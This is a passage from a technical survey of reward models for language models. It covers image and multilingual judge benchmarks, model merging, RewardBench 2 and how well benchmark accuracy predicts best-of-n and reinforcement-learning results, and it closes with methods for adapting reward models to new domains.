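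These scores measure how well a reward model follows a stated preference. Each of the four answers is the right one for one of the prompts, so a model that ignored the prompt and always gave the same answer the top score for its general quality would score exactly 25%. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, so the test doesn't show whether reward models can handle the vaguer way people describe what they like.

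Rewording the prompt often changed how the models ranked the same four answers. Skywork gave the same ranking under all three versions of a prompt in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, which wrote out a complete ranking, did so in only 16%.

### For and against learned rewards

The best argument for training a reward model on taste is that readers' choices have something in common, which training partly captures. The LitBench model generalized from Reddit stories to new machine-written ones. Xia and colleagues' model also did well at choosing among 16 new stories that people had ranked. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, it chose the lower-ranked story less than 30% of the time. Using a general judge instead also imposes a taste on users, because the judge has preferences that nobody selected with these readers in mind.

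One objection is that the votes come from a particular group. Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users tend to be male, educated and middle-aged, and that people also vote for social reasons. A more basic problem would remain even if the voters represented everyone. If 60% of readers prefer a dark ending and 40% a gentle one, pairwise training gives the dark ending a score about 0.41 higher, since σ(0.41) is 0.60. This difference accurately reflects how readers are split, but best-of-n then picks the dark ending whenever both are available, and reinforcement learning makes the policy write more dark endings, so the 40% who prefer gentle endings would rarely get one.

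A developer could let readers ask for the ending they want. The RMGAP scores suggest that current reward models would often fail to account for such requests. Some readers also don't know which ending they prefer until they have read it.

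## Text-trained reward models given images

Most of the reward models discussed so far judged only text. In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave a text reward model an example in which a user sends a photo of a food tray and asks what is still on it. One answer is "two portions of fries", and the other is "two hot dogs and some fries". Both are fluent, but the second doesn't match the photo. The model scored the right answer 0.57 and the wrong one 1.21. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores imply a 65% probability that the wrong answer is better.

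The reward model has no image input, so it would give the same two scores if there really were hot dogs on the tray. A vision-language model reads both images and text, so it can process the photo. But it outputs the next word rather than a score, and nobody has trained it to rank answers.

### Three ways to add vision

The simplest solution is to have a vision-language model describe the photo and then give the description to the text reward model. This works with any two such models, but a description like "a tray with leftover food" wouldn't be enough to answer the question.

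Developers can also merge the two models if both were built from the same language model. Li, Lin and colleagues merged Llama 3.2 Vision, which has 11 billion parameters, with each of two text reward models, Tulu 2.5 and Tulu 3, which have 8 billion each. All three come from Llama 3.1 8B. They combined the weights of the language layers that the models share, kept the parts of Llama 3.2 Vision that process images and the reward model's scoring layer, and did no further training.

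The third option is to train a vision-language model on preference pairs that include images. This costs the most, because someone has to collect the pairs.

### How well merging works

Li, Lin and colleagues tested pairwise accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,250 pairs of answers about images. It covers general requests, hallucinations (descriptions of things that aren't in the picture) and reasoning. They also used best-of-n with eight answers per question on two other test sets. TextVQA asks about text that appears in photos, and one part of MMMU-Pro puts a whole exam question inside a screenshot. The merged rows show one of the five merging methods they tried:

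| Scoring method | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | All pairs | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro screenshots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.2 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, prompted | 33.3 | 38.4 | 56.6 | 42.9 | 46.4 | 19.8 |
| Tulu 2.5, text only | 43.2 | 31.4 | 54.1 | 38.9 | 42.6 | 21.4 |
| Tulu 2.5 with a description | 44.8 | 37.8 | 57.2 | 43.8 | 43.2 | 23.4 |
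| Tulu 2.5, merged | 49.2 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 59.7 | 58.8 | 22.4 |
| Tulu 3, text only | 45.4 | 36.6 | 56.6 | 43.0 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| Tulu 3 with a description | 54.1 | 40.5 | 57.2 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 23.7 |
| Tulu 3, merged | 63.4 | 68.9 | 58.5 | 65.4 | 36.1 | 20.9 |

Merging raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench by more than 20 points over the text reward models. Most of the gain came from the hallucination pairs. In the tray example, the merged Tulu 2.5 model scored the right answer 2.59 and the wrong one 0.63.

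The best-of-n results are weaker. The merged Tulu 3 model did worse than random choice on TextVQA, even though it was the better of the two on VL-RewardBench. Another merging method gave Tulu 3 its highest VL-RewardBench accuracy, 66.0%, but only 28.3% on TextVQA. The TextVQA prompts asked for a single word or phrase, and a reward model trained on chat may favor answers that ignore this instruction. On the screenshots, using descriptions worked better than every merged model, perhaps because describing a screenshot turns the question into text.

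The evidence for the choice of merging settings was also weak. The researchers picked them using 400 image pairs, on which the merged models scored between 46.5% and 58.0%. A sample that small has a margin of error of about 5 points, which makes many of the settings hard to tell apart.

Reward models trained on image preferences vary widely in accuracy. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists four with about 7 billion parameters, which score 50.2%, 65.8%, 71.9% and 82.2% on VL-RewardBench. The merged Tulu 3 model scores about the same as the second of these, which is good for a model that needed image preferences only to choose its settings. The highest-scoring model is the paper's own, also called BaseReward, which was trained on 2.8 million pairs. Its training data draws on at least two of the three public datasets that supplied VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, so its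 92.2% on those pairs may partly reflect familiarity with the data.

### What a text-only score reveals about a benchmark

If a text reward model scored 70% on an image benchmark, a vision reward model's score of 75% would be weak evidence that the vision model uses the images. Running a text-only model first shows how much of a benchmark can be solved from the text alone.

On VL-RewardBench, both text reward models scored below 50%, so the wording must often favor the wrong answer. This follows from how Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) chose the benchmark's pairs. For the general and hallucination categories, they had four small vision-language models judge each pair three times and kept only the pairs that all four got wrong. People then removed pairs with bad labels or no clear winner. This process is likely to keep a pair if its wrong answer sounds right.

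The reasoning pairs didn't go through this filter, and the text reward models scored 54 to 57% on them. Below-chance scores on the other categories therefore don't mean that a model would score below 50% on ordinary pairs. When Li, Wei and colleagues drew pairs at random instead, Gemini models scored above 95%.

Removing the images from the merged Tulu 2.5 model's input lowered its score from 61.7% to 38.3% on hallucinations, but only from 61.0% to 58.8% on reasoning. On the standard part of MMMU-Pro, where the question is given as text next to the image, the model scored slightly higher without the image (32.1% compared with 30.3%). A good score on these reasoning questions is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can use images.

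### Training on text preferences and testing on images

Zhang and colleagues tested the transfer from text to images more directly. They turned the same vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, into a scalar reward model several times, each time with a different preference dataset. Some datasets contained images and others only text:

| Training data | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
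| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLAIF-V (images) | 73.2 | 72.4 | 65.3 |
| MMPR (images) | 78.7 | 64.1 | 69.8 |
| R1-Reward (images) | 75.6 | 89.4 | 61.7 |
| Olmo 2 (text) | 59.8 | 80.0 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback, clearest pairs (text) | 56.1 | 82.3 | 68.4 |
| SHP (text) | 35.9 | 68.2 | 55.9 |

(Another table in *BaseReward* gives 67.9 for R1-Reward on Multimodal RewardBench.)

A reward model trained without image preferences can evidently rank answers about images fairly well. The Olmo 2 data gave the best result in the last column. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the safety and mathematics in text datasets. On VL-RewardBench, where the wording is misleading, the text-trained models were well behind. Text preferences seem to teach a model much of what makes an answer good, but not to check every detail against the picture. The SHP result shows that the choice of text data also matters.

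Transfer from images to text is weaker. Adding image pairs to the text pairs did not improve performance on text benchmarks, where ordinary language models trained on the same text pairs outperformed the vision-language model. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a separate reward model for text and choosing between the two according to the input.

### Errors in seeing and errors in judging

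A reward model that picks the wrong answer about a photo may have misread the photo, or it may have read it correctly and still favored the more detailed answer. Li, Wei and colleagues conclude that misreading images is the main problem. Across the models they analyzed, error rates were above 67% when the mistake concerned whether an object was present or what it was, and averaged 41.8% on reasoning.

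Their filter undermines this comparison because it selected hard perception pairs but wasn't applied to the reasoning pairs. Qwen2-VL 7B, one of the models they cite, was wrong on 80.9% of the recognition pairs, but it was also one of the four models used in the filter, so it had to fail on those pairs for them to be included.

Another of their experiments suggests that the ability to judge also matters. Training a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to score answers raised its accuracy by 14.7 points, to 52.9%, and it did especially well on hallucinations. The training was meant to teach judging, so the model could probably already perceive some of the details it had been getting wrong. A cleaner test would give the judge a human-written description of each picture and count the errors that remain.

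*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tested models on 5,211 pairs in six domains. The best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72%. Most models had trouble with reasoning and safety, but reasoning was the easiest category on VL-RewardBench, so which ability looks weakest depends heavily on how researchers choose the pairs.

The successor, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), also covers answers that are images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: creating a picture from text, editing a picture, writing answers that mix text and pictures, and reasoning with images. As judges, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 to 80%, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 66 to 75%, and GPT-4o, which developers often use for judging, 59%. People scored above 90%, but the benchmark includes only pairs on which experts strongly agreed, which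 makes a high human score more likely. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have narrowed the gap.

### Adding sound and video

Reward models that judge more kinds of input can fail in more ways. *Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models as judges of answers involving text, images and sound, and identified three common failures: perception failure, modality dominance and cross-modal fusion failure.

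Suppose a video shows a man with a black dog and a white dog, and he points at the black one and says "this one is mine". The user asks which dog is the man's, and a judge must choose between an answer naming the black dog and one naming the white dog. If the judge mistakes the black dog for a shadow, that is a perception failure. If it perceives everything but relies on only one input, for instance by choosing the better-worded answer regardless of the video, that is modality dominance. If it registers both the pointing and the words but doesn't connect them, that is a fusion failure. Better image recognition would fix only the perception failure.

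Another benchmark with the same name comes from a separate project, *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). It has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks, including video, audio and 3D objects, and each pair comes with a criterion for judging it. For a question about how a painting conveys emotion, a technical answer wins if the criterion is art-historical accuracy, but a more evocative one wins if it is emotional resonance. The judge can also declare a tie, so random guessing would score about 33%.

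The best existing model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 66.5%. Models did particularly badly on generated audio, generated 3D objects and edited images. Jin and colleagues also found that models good at one understanding task tended to be good at others, and the same was true of generation tasks. This suggests some transfer between similar tasks, although differences in the models' overall ability would also produce this pattern.

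### When the language changes too

A reward model for a Kazakh assistant may have to deal with an unfamiliar language and an image at the same time. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated VL-RewardBench into 24 languages, 22 of them from M-RewardBench, plus Bengali and Kazakh. They tested 22 vision-language models as judges. These are some of the pairwise accuracies:

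| Judge | English | Kazakh | Average of 25 languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.6 | 62.0 | 68.8 |
| InternVL 3.5 14B | 62.0 | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.2 | 40.1 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.2 | 37.9 | 40.8 |

Kazakh was the hardest language for most of the judges. GPT-5 lost only about a point in Kazakh, so the translations must have kept most of what distinguishes the answers, and translation errors probably explain little of the difficulty. Translation quality still matters, since Qwen3-VL 32B's average fell from 68.8% to 58.1% when the researchers used the weakest of three translation models.

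Laskar and colleagues also write that cheaper versions of leading models often do well in English but collapse in other languages. Their figures don't support this for the two models they single out. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored just as poorly in English, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 54.6% in English and 56.4% on average.

LLaVA-Critic 7B, a model trained specifically to judge answers about images, averaged just 49.5%, but this low score may partly reflect formatting errors. Only 69.3% of its outputs followed the required format, and the researchers counted any verdict they couldn't read as wrong. If they couldn't read any of the badly formatted outputs, its accuracy on the rest was about 71%.

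The judges' choices also depend more on answer order outside English, which average accuracy doesn't show. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and measured the difference in accuracy. For the InternVL 3.5 models, the average difference was 15.8 points in English and 31.2 in other languages. For the Gemma 3 models, it rose from 5.1 to 10.0. A judge with 55% accuracy and a 30-point difference is right 70% of the time in one order and 40% in the other. If a developer used it to label training pairs, many labels would depend on which answer came first. Scalar reward models don't have this problem because they score each answer separately.

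In one example, a photo shows a dog on an orange leash tied to a bench. One answer describes this correctly, and a longer one adds that the bench is inscribed "WATSON BOWL". Judging in English, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected the longer answer because the inscription was made up. Judging the French translation, it chose the longer answer and described the inscription as correctly identified. The photo was the same both times, so translation alone reversed the verdict, although a model this inaccurate might also reverse its verdict after a small rewording in English.

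Training on preferences that combine images with text in multiple languages helped. Laskar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B on translated preference pairs from Multimodal RewardBench. The fine-tuned model was about 10 points more accurate on the translated VL-RewardBench than the original model prompted to explain its choice.

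## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts results in use

A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark doesn't always pick better answers or train a better policy. For English reward models used in other languages, the ranking by accuracy had a Kendall correlation of only 0.1 with the ranking by results.

### A benchmark built from new prompts

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, partly to predict results in use better. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. The researchers also checked the prompts against 20 common tests of language models and found no overlap. These are its six domains, with the scores of the leading reward model and a prompted judge:

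| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct result | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Declines the request | 96.7 | 88.1 |
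| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |

In the first five domains, a reward model has to pick one right answer out of four. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0, the model passes, because the gap between "green" and "brown" (1.6) is larger than the gap between "red" and "green" (0.4).

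Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, which may be because models must choose among four answers instead of two. One of the researchers' own reward models scored 88.9% on the original pairs and 72.6% on RewardBench 2. If its errors in comparing the correct answer with each wrong one were independent, the two extra answers alone would have lowered its score to 70%, so the drop doesn't show that the new prompts are harder.

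### Choosing answers and training a policy

To test best-of-n, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a policy derived from Llama 3.1, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests. They then had each of 113 reward models choose among the answers. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices. The team used a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice mattered less. The correlation may well be lower for a strong policy. The test also doesn't cover filtering by a threshold, which depends on score levels as well as rankings.

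For reinforcement learning, they trained the same policy with 17 different reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. The last two columns come from different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable with each other:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine that match the policy | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
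| Three that match but score poorly | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two trained on preferences for other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's average to only 54.5. A reward model that scored 21.9 on the benchmark did about as well, raising the average to 54.2.

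Benchmark scores were enough to identify a very bad reward model but not to rank the decent ones. Over all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and reinforcement learning result is 0.72. Without the three poor models, it is −0.72, while the correlation for best-of-n is still 0.66. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation for top models on the first RewardBench. The negative figure here comes from the mismatched models having the highest scores, so it doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. Among the nine matched models, a 19-point range in benchmark scores made almost no difference to the policy.

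Best-of-n sampling is closer than reinforcement learning to what the benchmark measures, because reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores and leads the policy to produce new kinds of answers.

Malik and colleagues emphasize matching the reward model to the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 share a base model, yet reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did much worse at training Tulu 3. Changing the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point didn't remove the gap. They therefore advise developers to copy a top reward model's recipe, starting from a model related to their own policy, instead of using the top reward model itself.

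It isn't clear why the match would matter so much. Reward models slightly favor answers from the language model they were built on, so a Llama-based one might pull a Tulu policy toward Llama's style, but the experiments didn't test this. The evidence on starting models also comes from just three mismatched reward models and one policy.

### Testing reward models where they disagree

Two good reward models will rank most answer pairs the same way, and those pairs can't show which model is better. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, tested ten reward models only where they disagreed most. They took 1,000 prompts from existing tests, rewrote them to make memorized answers less useful, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. After rescaling each reward model's scores to run from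 0 to 1, they computed the discrepancy between models A and B on answers 1 and 2:

D = |(A₁ − A₂) − (B₁ − B₂)|

The researchers measured the discrepancy between two reward models on a pair of answers as the absolute difference between their score gaps. For a prompt about what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave a shorter answer 0.907 and a longer one 0.319, a gap of 0.588. ArmoRM gave them 0.596 and 0.745, a gap of −0.149, so the discrepancy was |0.588 − (−0.149)| = 0.737. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, the researchers kept the ten cases with the largest discrepancy. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which answer was better in each of these 450 cases, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results to rank the reward models.

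Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with Claude in 91.6% of its cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, came last with 24.9%, behind a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa.

A reward model with an agreement rate of 24.9% may still be right about most pairs. When two models disagree about a pair, only one can be right, so the ten rates average about 50% however good the models are. Suppose two reward models both rank the same 95 of 100 pairs correctly and disagree about the other five, with one right about four of them and the other right about one. Their accuracies are 99% and 96%, but on those five pairs alone they score 80% and 20%.

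The rescaling can also affect which cases are chosen, because it divides every gap by the range of a model's scores across all prompts. A few extreme scores, or large offsets between prompts, would make all of that model's gaps look small.

The ranking hardly changed over five runs with different prompts and answers, and it doesn't seem to depend much on which language model is used to settle disputes. On 200 cases, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4-Plus agreed with one another 94.5 to 96% of the time, and each agreed with the majority of three human researchers at least 92.5% of the time.

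The ranking may depend more on what the judge is told to value. Claude's instructions listed seven qualities, including accuracy, conciseness and depth. Luo and colleagues identify no factual error in the losing answer in any of the five cases they describe in detail. In one case, both answers explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth, and Claude preferred the more detailed one. In another, both answers chose the same ending for a passage about an aggressive cat, and Claude preferred the one with clearer formatting. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model prefers answers that are correct, safe or on topic, so the same model could rank very differently on the two tests without either test being wrong. A judge told to consider only correctness might produce a different ranking.

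Luo and colleagues also used 4,500 disputed pairs to further train a reward model. They report that its RewardBench 2 score rose by 3.1 points, to 59.9%. But the six domain scores they list average 58.0%, which would be a gain of only 1.2 points. They didn't test whether a high place in their ranking leads to better policies.

### What a policy learns from a reward model's scores

The reward model that came last in that competition can still train a policy well. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used it for reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 4 billion parameters. They varied the prompts and the reward separately, with 5,000 prompts in every run. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions on many subjects, or open-ended chat. For mathematics and web questions, they could also use a verifier that compares the final answer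 with a known one. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME (harder mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended) | Arena-Hard (open-ended) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
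| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat with the reward model improved MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, so this gain doesn't show that the reward model is excellent at judging mathematics. Training on mathematics with a verifier also raised code scores by 24 points, even though those prompts contained almost no programming. Checking final answers to mathematics problems can't teach a policy to program, so most of that ability must have been in the policy already.

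Other results support this explanation. With 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the original model solved 33.3% of the problems at least once. After chat training it solved 36.7%, a difference of three problems out of 90, although its accuracy on a single attempt had risen by half. Training seems mostly to have made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, gained only 3 to 4 points on MATH500, whether it was trained on mathematics with a verifier or on chat with the reward model.

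Yin and colleagues attribute the MATH500 gains to better reasoning, since only 1.8% of the original model's responses were badly formatted. But they count endless repetition and similar breakdowns as reasoning errors. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the original model's responses ran to the length limit, compared with 1.4% after chat training. Some of the MATH500 gains may therefore come from the model learning to finish its answers.

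The run that used the reward model on mathematics prompts is better evidence about the reward model itself. It came within a point of the verifier run on MATH500 without using any reference answers. But a rough reward might be enough to bring out abilities the policy already has. A run with random rewards would help show how much the quality of the scores matters.

The open-ended results are more informative about the reward model. Training with a verifier left the AlpacaEval 2 score at or below 35.1%, while training with the reward model on chat prompts raised it to 61.2%. Llama's score rose from 20.8% to 35.1% with the reward model on chat prompts, but only to about 23% with a verifier. The reward model evidently supplied information about good conversation that final-answer checks didn't. The policy trained with the reward model also wrote longer answers, but it kept most of its lead on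 Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting.

Language models judged both open-ended tests, so these scores don't measure how much people would prefer the answers. The size of the gain also depends on the judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the AlpacaEval 2 scores were much lower, at 21.9% for chat training and 8.9% for mathematics with a verifier, though chat training still scored higher.

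In these experiments, a Llama-based reward model also worked well for a Qwen policy, so the advice to match the reward model to the policy has limits. Yin and colleagues repeated the chat training with two smaller reward models from the same series, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, and the two did about equally well. Both score about 9 points lower on RewardBench 2 than the larger model. Compared with the policy trained with the larger model, their policies did worse on AlpacaEval 2 (about 54%) but slightly better on Arena-Hard (80.3% and 81.3%). Benchmark accuracy was again a poor guide to how decent reward models would differ in use.

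### Overlap between training and test data

A benchmark score can also be too high because the reward model was trained on some of the test pairs. If a model has memorized 30% of the pairs and scores 80% overall, its accuracy on the rest is (80 − 30) / 70, or about 71%.

Hu and colleagues checked for this after OpenReward, their reward model that searches for evidence, gained less on RewardBench than on other tests. They found substantial overlap between RewardBench and the training data of two competing models, JudgeLRM and RM-R1, but very little with their own. The accuracies only partly fit the idea that overlap helped the competitors:

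| Reward model | PandaLM | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenReward | 79.4 | 77.7 |
| JudgeLRM | 72.4 | 74.5 |
| RM-R1 | 72.7 | 68.3 |

JudgeLRM was closer to OpenReward on RewardBench than on PandaLM, as one would expect if overlap had raised its score. RM-R1 was further behind. Rescoring all three models without the shared cases would show how much the overlap matters.

Developers can also fit a benchmark without training on its answers, by repeatedly choosing whichever version of a model scores best. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for their own, and they suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the first version. RewardBench 2 is now public too, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 500 of its cases to develop written guidance for judges, then tests the judges on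 the remaining 1,263, leaving out ties. The test cases are separate from the development cases but come from the same sources, so the result measures performance on a familiar kind of test.

Lambert and colleagues described the first RewardBench as including out-of-distribution queries. Whether a query is out-of-distribution depends on the reward model's training data. If the developer doesn't disclose that data, outsiders can't tell whether a high score reflects generalization or familiarity. Even if the data is published, searching it for exact copies would miss paraphrases, as well as pairs that the same language models wrote and labeled in the same way. Writing new prompts after a reward model's release rules out direct copying, but outsiders still need the training data to tell whether those prompts are a new kind of task for the model.

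## Adapting a reward model to a new domain

If a reward model ranks answers badly in a new domain, its developer can collect preferences from that domain and train the model further. In medicine or law, that means paying experts to compare thousands of answers. Several methods therefore try to adapt the model with only a handful of labeled examples from the new domain, or none.

### Merging with a language model that knows the domain

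Preference pairs about mathematics are scarce, but developers have already fine-tuned many language models on worked solutions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, merged such models with a general reward model built from the same pretrained model. The merged weights are

θ_merged = λ · θ_domain + (1 − λ) · θ_reward,

where λ is between 0 and 1. The scoring layer comes unchanged from the reward model.

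Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the pretrained model, 0.40 after preference training, and 0.80 after separate training on mathematics. With λ = 0.35, the merged weight is 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.54. This is the same as adding 35% of the mathematics change (+0.105) and 65% of the preference change (−0.065) to 0.50, so the merged model keeps only part of what each model learned.

Lin and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback and merged it with two mathematics models and a code model, using λ = 0.35. The last row shows the same reward model fine-tuned on a small set of mathematics pairs instead:

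| Reward model | Mathematics (RewardBench) | Code (RewardBench) | Hard chat | Safety | GSM8K, best of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 68.2 | 78.9 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 35.3 |
| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 40.7 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 84.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| Merged with the code model | 71.8 | 84.3 | 45.6 | 43.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics pairs | 68.7 | 79.1 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 35.2 |

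The GSM8K column is the best evidence that merging helps, because a reward model can rank many of RewardBench's mathematics pairs by style alone. In a second experiment, with Mistral models, merging raised accuracy on the RewardBench pairs from 55% to 85% but improved best-of-16 results on GSM8K by only 2.4 points. Merging with the code model didn't help the reward model choose programs. However, the researchers sampled the 16 programs for each problem at a very low temperature, so the programs were probably nearly identical and no reward model could have helped much.

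The losses on hard chat and safety are small, but the original model was already below chance on both, so they are weak evidence of how much a good reward model would lose. Lin and colleagues found that results got worse when λ was large, and they suggest values between 0.2 and 0.5. On the code pairs, the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers also shrank steadily as λ increased. This could slow reinforcement learning, though they didn't test whether it does.

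Choosing λ requires a few labeled pairs from the new domain, and Lin and colleagues tested whether those pairs would be more useful as training data. The last row suggests not, but the comparison is weak. The percentages they report for the mathematics pairs are consistent with a set of only 32, which would give four updates in one pass with batches of eight, and the learning rate was low. The merged models also benefited from the much larger datasets used to train the mathematics models.

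Merging requires a suitable model to merge with, and this experiment covered only mathematics and code. Merging text reward models with a vision-language model gave similarly uneven results.

### Learning features that carry over

A developer with plenty of unlabeled text from the new domain can use domain-adversarial training, an older machine learning method. The reward model learns from preference pairs in the old domain, while a small classifier learns to predict which domain a text comes from, using the reward model's hidden representations. The reward model is also trained to make the classifier fail, so it has to rely on features that both domains share. This can help if the same features make an answer good in both domains. If the criterion changes, the method could make the reward model less accurate in the new domain. For example, a detailed answer to a harmful request might end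 up with the same representation as a detailed answer to a harmless one, and the reward model would then score both highly.

Another option is to collect richer labels in the original domain, which requires no data from the new one. A preference label doesn't show whether the preferred answer was more correct, clearer or just longer. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) therefore gives a reward model two scoring layers. The first learns from preference pairs as usual, and the second learns to predict ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, using squared error as its loss. Both layers use the same hidden representation, so training on the ratings also changes the first layer's input. A developer can ignore the second layer after training.

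To test this outside the training distribution, the researchers trained reward models on 80,000 pairs from Skywork and used them on prompts from another dataset, Unified-Feedback. They used only ratings of answers already in the Skywork pairs, which added labels but no new text. Each reward model picked the best of up to 405 answers, and a larger reward model trained on Unified-Feedback judged the picks.

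With reward models based on Gemma 2B, the answers chosen by GRM, an earlier method for improving generalization, got worse as the number of answers to choose from grew. The answers chosen by the model trained with ratings kept getting better. With Mistral 7B, neither GRM nor a standard reward model showed clear signs of this problem, though the model trained with ratings still did best. The attribute scores may therefore matter most for small reward models. No people judged the chosen answers, so the gains could also partly reflect the biases of the larger reward model.

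On RewardBench, adding ratings raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.0% for a Gemma model trained on 40,000 pairs. The gain was largest on safety, where accuracy rose from 66.2% to 81.1%. However, the model with ratings trained on more data than the baseline (about 20,000 additional rated answers), and the baseline's results come from an earlier paper.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that if ratings and preferences tend to agree, an answer's average predicted rating is at least c times its preference score, minus a constant ε. The proof assumes that the hidden representations are bounded, which guarantees that a large enough ε exists, so the result is informative only if ε is small. The assumption that ratings and preferences tend to agree could also fail in a new domain, for instance one where people prefer brief answers but the average rating counts verbosity as a merit.

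### Reweighting an ensemble with a few pairs

A reward model trained on only five or ten labeled pairs from a new domain may memorize them. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) uses the pairs only to choose among reward models that already exist. In its method, HyRe, these models are 100 small scoring heads attached to one shared network. All the heads train on the same preferences, but each adds the output of its own fixed random network to its score, which keeps the heads from becoming identical. They can therefore agree on the pairs they were trained on and still disagree on unfamiliar ones.

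Each head k then ranks the labeled pairs from the new domain. If it gets Lₖ of them wrong, its weight is

wₖ = e^(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ e^(−Lⱼ),

so each additional error divides a head's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others. The final score is the weighted average of all the heads' scores. Suppose there are three heads and five labeled pairs. The last column shows how much higher each head scores answer A than answer B on a new request:

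| Head | Errors on five pairs | e^(−errors) | Weight | Score of A minus score of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.705 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.259 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.035 | −2.0 |

With equal weights, the average difference is −0.5 and the ensemble picks B. With the new weights, it is 0.705 − 0.130 − 0.070, or about 0.51, and the ensemble picks A. A head with unusually wide gaps between its scores would still have too much influence.

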